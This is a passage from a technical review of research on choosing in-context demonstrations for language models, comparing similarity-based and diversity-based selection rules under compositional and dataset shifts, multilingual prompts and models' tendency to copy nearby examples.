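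Gupta and colleagues applied set scoring to BM25, a standard measure of word overlap. When set scoring covered single words, Codex's accuracy on compositional splits fell from 52.8% to 49.5%. Accuracy rose from 51.0% to 60.2% when it covered phrases of up to four words, and from 50.0% to 61.2% when it covered pieces of the sentence's grammatical structure. All three versions avoid repetition, but only the two that covered phrases or grammatical structure improved accuracy. The single-word version chose sets that contained fewer of the query's phrases and structures than the sets BM25 chose without set scoring.

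More varied data can make the examples in a context less likely to contain the rules that the next item needs. *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024), which reports experiments on two artificial datasets, SCAN and COGS, suggests that this is why its models were more inclined to memorise COGS, the more diverse of the two.

The best evidence for a separate effect of variety comes from *How Do In-Context Examples Affect Compositional Generalization?* (An, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which introduces CoFe, a test suite in which models translate simple English sentences into logical forms. A demonstration might use "in a room" to describe the object, as in "The goose rolled a baby in a room", while the query uses it to describe the subject, as in "Jackson in a room observed a baby". Nearly all the words in each query occur somewhere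 in its ten demonstrations, but the combination being tested never does.

An and colleagues chose the demonstrations one at a time, comparing the parse tree $T$ of the query with the tree $T'$ of each candidate:

$$w_p\,|P(T) \cap P(T')| + w_s\,\big|S(T) \cap [S(T') - S(C)]\big| - w_c\,\text{depth}(T')$$

Here $P$ stands for the words in a tree, $S$ for its grammatical structures, and $C$ for the examples already chosen. The first term has by far the largest weight and ensures that the words are covered. The second rewards structures that the candidate shares with the query. Subtracting $S(C)$ excludes structures that the chosen examples already contain, which makes the set less repetitive. The last term penalises complicated sentences. Switching these terms on and off tests similarity, diversity and complexity separately.

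Structural similarity had the broadest effect. It raised the average accuracy of code-davinci-002, the version of Codex used in the other studies, from 60.9% to 75.6% across five kinds of query. Accuracy rose 25 points on queries with more chained clauses than any example, but only 4.5 points on queries with a phrase in a new position, as in the sentence about Jackson.

An and colleagues tested diverse examples on the three harder kinds of query, and diversity clearly helped only with moved phrases. Simpler examples also helped with these queries, by about 10 points over complicated ones. The repetitive and varied prompts for these queries contained the same average share of the query's words and structures, so coverage does not explain the gain from diversity.

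One failure suggests that repetitive examples can mislead a model. The query was "A girl in the house slept", and the model got it wrong when the prompt repeatedly showed "slept" directly after a simple subject. It answered correctly when only one example had this pattern. This resembles the minimum-norm model, which gives too much weight to details that recur across examples. It also fits the Bayesian account, since a prompt in which every subject is simple offers no evidence against a rule that subjects are always simple.

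The result comes from one run on artificial sentences, and the less repetitive examples may also have been simpler, which helped on its own. It supports the idea that variety helps beyond coverage for one of three kinds of query. In the other experiments, most of the benefit appears to come from coverage. Rules that select varied examples do better than TopK partly because they include parts that would otherwise be missing, and rules that select for those parts directly usually do better still. This agrees with the coverage theorem of Xiao and colleagues, though the gains here are on real programs.

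### Topics and lengths

The benefit of coverage is much smaller on ordinary benchmarks. Gupta and colleagues found that choosing examples as a set slightly lowered Codex's accuracy on school mathematics, from 68.1% to 67.4%. GPT-Neo's accuracy on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, dropped from 76.7% to 61.5%. For one mathematics problem about the inner volume of three boxes, the rule selected an example about a box with thick walls and then, to cover the word "three", one about the total length of three sticks, which had little to do with the reasoning.

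*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, published in September 2025, covers topics instead of words. A small network estimates how much the query needs each topic ($x_t$) and how much an example covers it ($d_t$). The method also measures how often the language model answers questions on that topic correctly without examples ($m_t$). It then scores each example by

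$$\sum_t \frac{x_t \, d_t}{m_t}$$

and, after each choice, counts only coverage that the chosen examples do not already provide. Dividing by $m_t$ gives more weight to topics on which the model is weak.

With eight demonstrations and models of up to 8 billion parameters, this method beat Set-BSR by about 1.6% in relative terms, or roughly one percentage point. The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time from the version for Llama-3.2-1B. Scores on three datasets fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points when the method ignored what earlier examples had covered, and by 1.3 to 1.8 points when it ignored what the model already knew. The second result fits the expectation that coverage matters more for things the model does not already know. None of the six datasets had a compositional or otherwise shifted test, so the study did not test whether topic coverage helps more on such queries.

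The demonstrations in a prompt can also show the right operation but at a smaller scale than the query requires. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues tested this in *BDH-CQ* (August 2026), using a system with 150 million parameters that solves puzzles made of coloured grids. The system is not a language model, but it learns each puzzle's rule in context. One puzzle required sorting coloured bars by height. When the demonstrations had at most four bars, the system solved none of 24 queries with eight bars. With one eight-bar demonstration in the prompt, it solved 12 of the same 24 on its first attempt, and 13 with two attempts.

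The same change had a smaller effect on a puzzle about frames inside frames. When every demonstration had fewer frames than the query, the system solved 15 of 24 on the first attempt and 19 within two attempts. Including one demonstration with as many frames as the query raised these scores to 16 and 24.

Engdahl and colleagues attribute this to coverage. However, the eight-bar demonstration also made the set more varied in length and closer to the query, and they did not compare it with another new example of a different length. In a related run with short demonstrations, only 3 of 24 eight-bar answers had the right dimensions, so the longer example may have helped mainly by showing how large the answer should be. With the longer example, half the queries still failed on the first attempt.

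### When examples of the parts hurt

If coverage were enough, more examples of each part should never make a combined task harder. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found in October 2025 that they often do. They gave 12 open models tasks like this one, where an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the two words":

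| Kind of example | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites only | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand |
| Swap only | Sad Less # | Less Sad |
| Both | * Eager Proud # | Humble Listless |
| Query | * Rich Humble # | Proud Poor |

The models already knew opposites but had to learn from the prompt what the symbols meant. Across nine such tasks, Liu and colleagues varied the number of examples of each kind. Adding examples of the combined task helped, but adding examples of the simple tasks usually hurt. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy fell by 7.5 points as the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30. The main comparison started at two examples of each simple task, so it does not show that leaving them out would be best.

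The models often erred by doing only one of the two operations, and they did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of that operation. They seemed to match the query to whichever examples shared its symbols, without recognising that two symbols together called for both steps. In this setting, an example of one operation is also evidence that the task is to do that operation alone. With 30 examples of each simple task and 2 of the combined one, 60 of the 62 demonstrations are evidence for the wrong task. The idea that demonstrations identify the task can therefore explain the decline, but coverage cannot, because it is complete throughout.

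Writing out the intermediate step in the combined examples did not reliably fix the problem, because the models sometimes did both operations in a step that required only one. Liu and colleagues then numbered the steps in every example and put question marks where a simple example had no step. An example of swapping became "Step 1: ???, Step 2: Sad Less #, Step 3: Less Sad". With 30 examples of each simple task and 2 of the combined one, accuracy averaged over the 12 models was 63.6% with ordinary examples, 66.7% with the intermediate step and 73.4% with numbered steps. Accuracy was higher with numbered steps than with ordinary examples for 11 of the 12 models.

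Many errors in the tests by An and colleagues also came from putting the right parts in the wrong places. On sentences with deeper nesting than any example, code-davinci-002 gave a fully correct answer only 26% of the time, yet its answers contained 96.8% of the correct words. The mistakes were mostly misplaced or extra words.

The calendar requests are easier in this respect because ordinary English shows how the parts fit together. For example, "a meeting with Jake's supervisor" means that the supervisor should be invited. This may be why covering the query's words helped in Levy and colleagues' experiments even when the pool had no combined examples, while the arbitrary symbols in the later study gave the models no such guidance. Liu and colleagues did not test the most capable models of the time, which may recognise a combined task more readily. For models that do not, a rule that fills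 the prompt with separate parts should also keep some examples of the combination, or mark which step each part belongs to.

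## Experiments that compare selection rules when the dataset changes

For the calendar and geography tests, researchers split one dataset so that the queries needed unseen combinations. Often, though, prompt writers simply have no labelled examples from the same dataset as their queries and must take them from a different one. Xiao and colleagues tested this case with reviews, quiz questions, reading passages and mathematics. Their results support the claim that variety helps more under a shift only if a diversity rule does better relative to TopK when the demonstrations come from another dataset than when they come from the queries' own dataset.

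### When examples and queries come from the same dataset

*Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Margatina, Schick and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison without a dataset shift. It tested 15 GPT and OPT models, with up to 30 billion parameters, on 24 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. The similarity rule, TopK, chose the examples most similar to each query. The diversity rule sorted the pool into 16 clusters and took one example from each, so every query got the same varied prompt. TopK did best, by a wide margin in classification. The diversity rule usually came second, slightly ahead of random selection. Choosing the least similar examples instead of the most similar ones lowered accuracy considerably.

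That diversity rule ignores the query, so the comparison tests variety against relevance. Kapuriya and colleagues combined the two by taking the 3K examples nearest to the query and using maximal marginal relevance (MMR) to choose K of them. They compared this with plain TopK across all 24 combinations of four datasets, three models and two similarity measures. MMR did better in 15, tied in two and did worse in seven. Twelve of the 15 relative gains were 3.2% or less, and the best setting usually gave similarity to the query at least half the weight.

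Even these modest gains are hard to attribute to variety. One gain, of 2.7%, came from prompts with a single demonstration, where MMR and TopK should pick the same example. The three largest, of about 9% to 10%, came from settings where the MMR prompt also had more demonstrations than the TopK prompt, because Kapuriya and colleagues tuned the number of demonstrations separately for each method.

Choosing examples by their similarity to the query also helps in much longer prompts. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (Lu, Jhajj and colleagues, 2026) tested translation from English into ten languages with little digital text. Fifty examples retrieved by word overlap worked about as well as 250 chosen without retrieval.

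Xiao and colleagues tested their four selection rules mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B with four demonstrations from the same dataset as the queries. Each figure is the average of ten runs. The runs used different random draws for random selection and Div, and different orderings of the same examples for TopK and TopK-Div.

| Dataset | Random | TopK | Div | TopK-Div |
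|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.3 | 94.1 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 71.2 | 72.5 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 81.7 |
| GeoQuery (database queries) | 12.5 | 62.8 | 33.8 | 71.1 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 76.0 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 73.3 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that diversity-aware rules do better on more challenging tasks. But which of these rules does best varies by task. On GeoQuery, TopK-Div beats TopK by 8 points, while Div gets about half of TopK's score. On SQuAD, Div beats TopK by 2 points, while TopK-Div does not beat TopK. To benefit on both datasets, a prompt writer would need to know beforehand which kind of diversity to use.

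### Reviews, common sense and reading

To test dataset shift, Xiao and colleagues kept the queries fixed and took the four in-context examples from a different dataset. Film-review queries from SST-2 got examples from IMDB, which also has film reviews, or from Amazon. CommonsenseQA queries got examples from ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and queries from SciQ, a science reading dataset, got examples from SQuAD.

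| Queries | Demonstrations | Llama: TopK | Llama: TopK-Div | Llama: Div | Gemma: TopK | Gemma: TopK-Div | Gemma: Div |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 93.9 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 93.8 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 91.1 | 88.6 |
| SST-2 | Amazon | 89.5 | 89.6 | 86.6 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | CommonsenseQA | 72.4 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 74.6 |
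| CommonsenseQA | ARC-Easy | 66.7 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 68.9 | 69.5 | 68.6 |
| SciQ | SciQ | 72.8 | 73.6 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 74.8 | 76.5 |
| SciQ | SQuAD | 71.4 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 74.6 |

The change from film reviews to shopping reviews is the paper's leading example of a shift that favours diversity. With Llama, TopK-Div scored 89.60% and TopK 89.50%, a difference of one review in a test of 1,000. Div, the other diversity-aware rule, scored 86.64% with Llama but was the best of the three with Gemma.

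Across the eight shifted settings in the table, TopK-Div beat TopK by an average of 0.4 points, and Div trailed TopK by 0.1. The results are more favourable to the diverse methods when compared with the unshifted tests, where examples came from the queries' own dataset. Relative to TopK, TopK-Div did better under shift in seven of the eight settings, with an average gain of 0.75 points over all eight. Div did better in five, with an average gain of 0.4 points.

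These differences are close in size to the noise. Xiao and colleagues ran TopK and TopK-Div only once in each of these settings. In their unshifted tests on SST-2, reordering the same four examples produced a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.2 to 0.5 points. The choice of test questions adds more uncertainty. If exactly one of two rules leads to the right answer on 50 of 1,000 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.7 points.

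The direction is still fairly consistent, but nearly all of TopK-Div's relative improvement comes from the film-review queries, where it scored 0.4 to 1.5 points below TopK before the shift and level or slightly above after it. Variety may protect against the shift, or TopK may have lost an advantage it had only in the unshifted test. A pool of film reviews is likely to contain some that closely resemble the query, while a pool of shopping reviews contains far fewer. Without close matches, a rule designed to find them has little advantage, so the rules should score about the same even if variety has no effect. The accuracies with Llama and IMDB examples (90.8%, 90.8% and 90.7%) are consistent with this.

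On CommonsenseQA the effect is smaller. When the examples came from ARC-Easy, TopK-Div's lead over TopK grew from 0.4 to 1.0 points with Llama and from 0.5 to 0.6 with Gemma. Xiao and colleagues mistakenly attribute the Llama figures to Div. On SciQ, Div led TopK by 1.0 to 1.6 points with or without the shift.

### Database queries

The gains on GeoQuery are much larger. Xiao and colleagues report that TopK-Div's relative improvement over TopK grows on the compositional splits described in the previous section. Their detailed results for CodeLlama, a version of Llama trained on code, are less uniform. The table shows average results across the models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, with gains calculated from unrounded figures.

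| Test split | TopK, 4 shots | TopK-Div, 4 shots | Gain | TopK, 8 shots | TopK-Div, 8 shots | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 61.7 | 70.8 | 9.2 | 67.3 | 75.6 | 8.3 |
| New mix of combinations | 38.5 | 44.2 | 5.7 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 2.9 |
| New program templates | 39.5 | 53.7 | 14.2 | 53.4 | 61.4 | 8.0 |
| Longer programs | 28.6 | 39.6 | 11.0 | 39.4 | 44.1 | 4.7 |

With four demonstrations, the gain over TopK in percentage points was larger on two of the three shifted splits than on the ordinary split, but with eight it was larger on none of them. Gains on the shifted splits look larger in relative terms because TopK's accuracy is lower there. For example, an 11-point gain on 28.6% is a 38% improvement, while a 9-point gain on 61.7% is a 15% improvement. Even in relative terms, with eight demonstrations only the split with new templates showed a larger gain than the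 ordinary split.

TopK-Div beat TopK in all 24 of these comparisons, so its advantage on this task is well supported, but that advantage doesn't depend on a shift. Div lost to TopK in all 24, often by 20 points or more, because its fixed subset of 100 examples rarely contains one close enough to the query to serve as a model for the program.

Diversity seems to help partly by making up for a poor measure of similarity. In another test, Xiao and colleagues measured similarity by the keywords in the examples' correct programs instead of the wording of their questions. This isn't possible in practice, because the query's correct program is unknown. With Gemma-2-9B and four demonstrations, TopK rose from 61.1% to 79.6% and TopK-Div from 70.4% to 84.3%, so TopK-Div's lead shrank from 9.3 points to 4.7. This fits the coverage explanation, since examples with similar wording may leave out an operation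 that the program needs.

### School problems as examples for harder ones

The mathematics test is the clearest case of queries that are harder than the demonstrations. The demonstrations came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems on which Llama-3.1-8B scored about 82%. The queries were 500 problems from PRM800K, on which it scored about 42%. Xiao and colleagues tested two Llama and two Gemma models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, with four and with eight demonstrations, for eight settings in total.

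Their table of results includes a row labelled "Average" that cannot be right. It gives Div an average of 64.26% with GSM8K demonstrations, although no rule scored above 62% in any of those settings. The published averages match the sums over the eight settings divided by six. Dividing by eight gives these figures:

| Demonstrations | Random | TopK | Div | TopK-Div |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K (same dataset as the queries) | 46.4 | 48.7 | 46.7 | 48.7 |
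| GSM8K (easier problems) | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.2 | 47.3 |

The mistake affects every rule equally, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it exaggerates the differences between them by a third. With GSM8K examples, Div leads TopK by 0.9 points, not 1.2, and is ahead in seven of the eight settings. With PRM800K examples, Div is 2.1 points behind, so switching to GSM8K moves the comparison by about 3 points in Div's favour. This is the paper's best support for the claim that diversity helps more when the dataset changes.

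This result supports only Div. TopK-Div matched TopK in both rows. The shift helped random selection almost as much as it helped Div, moving it from 2.3 points behind TopK to 0.3 ahead. Random selection and Div both use examples further from the query than TopK does, which again suggests that the main change was in how much a close match helps.

The eight settings are also not fully independent. The selection rules don't depend on the language model, so for a given number of shots, all four models got the same TopK examples for each query. A lead of 0.9 points is between four and five of the 500 problems.

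With random selection and Div, accuracy rose by 1.2 and 1.5 points, respectively, when easier problems replaced examples from the queries' own dataset. Format may be one reason, since the prompt asked for the result after four hash signs, as in GSM8K's own solutions. Whatever the cause, "robustness" is an odd term for how a method responds to a change that improves its accuracy.

GSM-Plus-Mini, a set of altered GSM8K problems, provides a milder shift. Xiao and colleagues write that diversity brings a larger improvement on it than on GSM8K. Averaged over their three main models and both shot counts, TopK-Div's lead over TopK grew from 0.1 points on GSM8K to 0.3 on GSM-Plus-Mini, but Div went from 0.3 points ahead of TopK to 0.3 behind.

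They also tried a rule that takes one example from each cluster and uses the same prompt for every query, much like the rule Margatina and colleagues used. It beat TopK in nine of 12 comparisons on the two school-mathematics datasets, but its average gain was close to zero because it scored 5.4 and 2.7 points below TopK with Mistral and four demonstrations. A fixed prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, even if its examples are varied.

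### What a single demonstration reveals

Reading comprehension experiments can separate the effect of variety among examples from the effect of their distance from the query. A prompt with only one demonstration has no variety, so if random selection beats TopK because its examples differ from each other, it should have no advantage at one shot and gain one only with more demonstrations.

Xiao and colleagues ran this test on SQuAD. The table shows the difference from TopK in percentage points, averaged over the three main models.

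| Demonstrations | Random | Div | TopK-Div |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.3 | +1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | +2.2 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| 8 | +1.2 | +1.4 | +0.4 |

Random selection's advantage was as large with one demonstration as with four, and smaller with eight. About three quarters of Div's four-shot advantage was present with one demonstration. TopK-Div, which varies the set while staying close to the query, made almost no difference. On this dataset, the nearest example is therefore worse for some reason than a more distant one, which explains most of the apparent benefit of diversity. A small part of Div's gain may come from variety, but these results aren't enough to show that.

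A distant example isn't generally better, though. On GeoQuery with one demonstration, Llama-3.1-8B scored 37% with the nearest example and 3% with a random one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ because the models can already read a passage and answer a question. On SQuAD, one example mostly shows them the expected form of the answer, and almost any example can do that. On GeoQuery, the models have to learn the query language from the prompt.

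Xiao and colleagues speculate that the nearest example is worse on SQuAD because the passages contain a lot of text unrelated to the question, so TopK matches the query on irrelevant details. To test this, they had another model, DeepSeek-R1, cut out the irrelevant parts. They describe this both as removing about half of the text and as keeping only the most relevant third. They also contradict themselves on which passages they shortened in one version of the test, but in the other they clearly shortened both the demonstrations and the queries.

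Shortening everything raised accuracy, averaged over three models and three prompt lengths, by 2.8 points under TopK, 2.0 under Div and 1.6 under random selection. Div's lead over TopK fell from 1.5 points to 0.7, and with one demonstration, random selection's lead fell from 2.3 points to 0.5. These results fit the idea that irrelevant text leads TopK to choose worse demonstrations.

Xiao and colleagues also conclude that the value of diversity goes "beyond coverage". They reason that Div did relatively well on the noisy passages without matching the query closely, so it must have some other strength, perhaps a mix of sentence structures and styles of argument. But they did not measure sentence structure, and Div beat TopK here even with a single example, so it does not need a varied set to do so. The test does show that coverage of the query is not the whole explanation, but it reveals a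 weakness of close matches rather than a strength of varied sets. Close matches could also do harm by encouraging a model to copy their answers.

The evidence for Div is weaker still when the similarity measure changes. With BERTScore, which compares texts word by word, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.4 to 1.2 points lower under Div than under TopK in all four reading tests. With BM25, Div scored higher than TopK in both tests on SQuAD but lower in both on SciQ. Random selection still beat TopK on SQuAD under every measure, so the problem with near neighbours on that dataset does not depend on one embedding model.

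### Hard questions within a dataset

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of variety depends on how hard a question is within a dataset. They fine-tuned a model on each dataset and called a test question hard if that model got it wrong without demonstrations. On GeoQuery, TopK-Div beat TopK by 5.1 points on easy questions and 10.7 on hard ones, averaged over two models. They attribute the larger gain on hard questions to coverage, because harder questions usually need more parts.

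In the published SQuAD results, TopK-Div scored 0.9 points lower than TopK on easy questions and 2.2 points higher on hard ones. The percentages are consistent with only 135 hard questions and 865 easy ones. On the hard questions, TopK-Div got five more right than TopK with Gemma and one more with Llama. On the easy questions, it got three fewer right with Gemma and 12 fewer with Llama. The GeoQuery result is convincing, but the SQuAD differences are too small to interpret.

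Model size had no obvious effect on TopK-Div's advantage over TopK. On GeoQuery with four shots, the advantage was 8.3 points with the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 10.9 points with the 70-billion-parameter one. These models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that it is still unclear why diversity helps. They write that coverage can explain some of their findings but not the results on mathematics, reading and shifted queries. Coverage explains the large effect on GeoQuery well, and most of the effects it doesn't explain are small.

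### Examples that are too far away

If distance from the query sometimes helps, it must stop helping at some point. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested demonstrations well past that point. They replaced the input of each of 16 demonstrations with a random sentence from an unrelated text collection, but kept the task's labels and the prompt's layout. For example, a prompt for judging reviews would pair "positive" and "negative" with sentences that are not reviews.

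With these demonstrations, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of four combinations of model and prompting method. The exception was MetaICL, a small model with extra training in in-context learning, when it predicted the answer in the usual way. Min and colleagues suspect that this training had taught it to rely on simpler features of the prompt, such as its format. GPT-J, using the same method, did worse on multiple-choice questions with these demonstrations than with none.

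Random sentences from a large collection are varied, so this experiment shows that variety can't replace relevance. Using Amazon reviews as examples for a film-review query is a much milder change, because they still demonstrate the task of judging a review. That may be why accuracy fell by only 3 to 5 points in most of those transfers.

How far examples can differ from the query before they hurt performance depends on the model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, gave models examples from one reasoning dataset and queries from another, and compared the results with prompts that had no examples. On LogicalDeduction, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles, examples chosen by word overlap from three other logic datasets lowered the score of the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 by 19 to 20 points. Examples chosen in the same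 way raised the 27-billion-parameter version's score by 6 to 9 points.

The selection rule also mattered for the small model. It lost 19 to 20 points when examples were chosen by word overlap, but changed by only −2.3 to +2.0 points when they were chosen by embedding similarity. This gap is far larger than any between TopK and the diversity rules in the transfers with reviews and quiz questions.

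Liu and colleagues examined the LogicalDeduction queries that the 27-billion-parameter model got wrong without examples but right with them. Most of the retrieved examples had reasoning chains with the same few structures. Liu and colleagues suggest that this lack of structural variety may limit how much a model gains from another domain. The hypothesis is reasonable but still needs testing, since they did not compare varied sets of examples with uniform ones, and each prompt drew on a single source dataset.

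*Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval* (2026) describes a related method that compares texts by the activity of neurons that behave alike across domains, then applies MMR to encourage variety. Each prompt contains two examples, and the first is always the nearest, so variety can affect only the choice of the second.

### Several languages in one prompt

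The best tests that mix sources within a single prompt use different languages as the sources. In *Blessing of Multilinguality*, Tu, Xue and Shi (2025) asked questions in languages with little digital text, such as Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. They compared six demonstrations in English with six in a random mix of well-resourced languages. For two of the three datasets, both sets of demonstrations contained the same problems in translation. This avoids a difficulty in most experiments on variety, where the more varied set also contains different problems.

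Over eight models and three datasets, the mixed prompts beat the English ones in 18 of 24 comparisons. These are the average accuracies of Llama-3.1-8B on the less-resourced languages:

| Language of the demonstrations | School mathematics | Meaning of a word in context | Cause and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.1 | 44.4 | 55.9 |
| Mix of well-resourced languages | 66.0 | 57.1 | 66.1 |
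| Same as the query | 68.5 | 62.9 | 71.6 |

Gains of 9 to 13 points are much larger than those in the transfers between English datasets. Other models gained less; GPT-3.5, for example, improved by 6.8 and 2.2 points on the first two datasets and lost 0.7 on the third. Demonstrations in the query's own language beat the mix in 22 of 24 comparisons, so variety again substituted for relevant examples without improving on them.

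Any single language other than English might have done as well as the mix, so Tu and colleagues tested such prompts too. Chinese was the best of these languages, and the mix beat it in 14 of 21 comparisons. If the two were equally good and the comparisons independent, the mix would win at least 14 about 9% of the time. The evidence for mixing languages is therefore weaker than the evidence for using languages other than English.

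Tu and colleagues suggest that the mixed-language prompt works like an average of the single-language prompts. This fits the "hit or miss" argument for variety, since a prompt writer who doesn't know which language will help most can include several.

A control experiment complicates this account. The researchers kept the demonstrations in English and put an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence before each one. With Llama-3.1-8B on cause and effect, accuracy was 55.5% when these sentences were in English and 64.7% when they were in several languages. Translating the demonstrations as well raised accuracy only to 66.2%. On word meaning, the corresponding figures were 47.9%, 56.0% and 57.2%. On these two datasets, most of the gain came from the presence of irrelevant foreign text.

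Some of the improvement may come from the model giving answers in the expected form more often. The word-meaning test uses yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score about 50%. With English demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 30% on the Persian questions, which suggests that it often failed to give either answer in the expected form. With mixed demonstrations, it scored 58%. Foreign text in the prompt may have prepared the model to handle a question in another language without improving its grasp of word meanings. This explanation fits the mathematics results less well, because the answers are numbers and the written solutions were in English under every condition.

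More recent methods also mix languages, but in a planned order. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for mixed-language text, describes prompts whose examples move step by step from the query's language to English. *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey from October, reports that gradual switching beat ordinary cross-lingual prompting by 6.0 points in the target languages and by 14.7 points in the low-resource ones. Unlike a random mix, the gradual order provides intermediate steps between the two languages. Researchers could shuffle the same examples to measure how much of the gain comes from the order.

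## Experiments on copying and on faulty examples

On SQuAD, a single nearby example helped less than a random one, so a close match can be a worse choice even when the prompt has no other examples. The model may copy the nearby example's answer when the query needs a different one, or repeat a mistake in its reasoning. Varied prompts might limit both problems because fewer of their examples resemble the query.

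### Repeating the neighbour's answer

Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) named the copying effect in *Z-ICL*. In one of their examples, the query was a review of a player that may be cool but costs too much. The prompt contained a very similar complaint, and the model tended to give the query whatever label that complaint had.

To measure the copying effect, researchers had two models, with 6 and 20 billion parameters, judge product reviews. They put the query itself among the demonstrations, with either the right or the wrong label. The table shows how often each model gave the query the same label as its copy.

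| Label on the copy | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 91% | 94% |
| Wrong | 74% | 82% |

With ordinary examples, GPT-J gave the wrong label for about 16% of these reviews. When one of the examples was a mislabelled copy of the query, it gave the wrong label 74% of the time.

Copying can also help. Suppose a model copies its neighbour on a share $c$ of queries, the neighbour's answer is right for the query with probability $m$, and the model is right with probability $a$ when it does not copy. Its accuracy is then

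$$cm + (1 - c)\,a = a + c\,(m - a)$$

so copying helps if $m$ is greater than $a$ and hurts if it is smaller. In the experiment, $m$ was 1 or 0, and $c$ is the difference between the two accuracies. GPT-J was right 91% of the time with the right label and 26% with the wrong one, which suggests that it copied on about 65% of queries. For GPT-NeoX the figure is 76%.

This is a reason to expect variety to help more under a shift. If $c$ is 0.5, $m$ is 0.95 and $a$ is 0.85, copying adds 5 points. If the examples come from another domain, $m$ might fall to 0.6 and $a$ to 0.8. Copying would then subtract 10 points, because resemblance to a solved example would no longer be a reliable shortcut. These numbers are invented, and $c$ might also fall under a shift, because the nearest example would be less similar to the query.

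The measured rates may not apply to ordinary prompting. Lyu and colleagues used the "channel" method, which compares how probable the query's text is after each label, rather than how probable each label is after the text. A model that has just processed the same text after one label may well assign the text a higher probability after that label.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, ran a similar test with ordinary label prediction, using film reviews, ten demonstrations and models from the LLaMa and Falcon families. Accuracy was not perfect when the examples included one copy of the query, labelled by the same rule as the rest, but it was perfect with four copies, even when the rule swapped "positive" and "negative". Kossen et al. conclude that the models do not simply look up the nearest example.

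The difference between one copy and four matters for selection rules because TopK can fill a prompt with near-duplicates that all have the same answer. A rule that penalises repetition would usually include fewer of them, so the model might still rely on the rest of the prompt. But the experiment used exact copies with useful labels, so it does not show how strongly four merely similar examples would mislead a model.

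### When every part of the answer is in the prompt

Copying is hard to separate from poor coverage, because a prompt full of near neighbours may also lack something that the query needs. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published a test that avoids this problem. Each prompt defines word endings for four properties and shows three of the four possible combinations. In a shortened version of one prompt, "small" adds *-il*, "big" adds *-or*, "one" adds *-um* and "many" adds *-nak*:

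| Request | Answer |
|---|---|
| small one gib | gib-il-um |
| small many vok | vok-il-nak |
| big one zud | zud-or-um |
| big many wug | ? |

The correct answer is *wug-or-nak*. A model that copies the ending of the "big one" example will answer *wug-or-um*. The query is out-of-distribution because no example shows "big" and "many" together. Coverage is still complete because the prompt defines both endings. The words and endings change from prompt to prompt, so a model cannot answer from memory.

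Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of these two answers in 17 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Six models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability, eight gave it 30% or less, and three fell in between. Size alone does not explain the difference. Pythia-12B, from an older family, gave the copied answer 80%, while Qwen3-1.7B gave it 9% and Qwen3-8B almost nothing.

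They then deleted the closest example, which left the definitions of all the endings in place. The table gives their average log-probabilities as odds between the two answers.

| Model | Full prompt | Closest example deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 8:1 for the copied answer | 3:1 for the correct answer |
| Pythia-2.8B | 7:1 for the copied answer | 4:1 for the correct answer |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2:1 for the copied answer | 28:1 for the correct answer |
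| OLMo-2-7B | 10:1 for the correct answer | 53:1 for the correct answer |
| Qwen3-8B | 7,900:1 for the correct answer | 6,600:1 for the correct answer |

Deleting unrelated lines barely changed the two Pythia models' preferences, so a close example can do harm in models that copy even when nothing is missing from the prompt. This harm did not occur in a model like Qwen3-8B.

A model can also rank the correct answer above the copied one without producing it. With the full prompt, the six copying models wrote the correct form at most 5% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers continued training a small model while penalising attention from ten of its components to the misleading ending. That attention almost disappeared, but the model still never wrote the correct form. Discouraging copying therefore helps only if the model can work out the answer some other way.

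### How training can encourage copying

A model's tendency to copy also depends on the examples it saw in training. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on prompts that contained solved examples. They compared choosing these examples at random, by similarity to the training query, and by a mixed method they call contrastive. In the contrastive method, half of the training prompts had random examples and a quarter had similar ones. In the last quarter, one example was chosen with a preference for similarity and the rest were random. Some prompts also included a paraphrase of the query with its correct answer.

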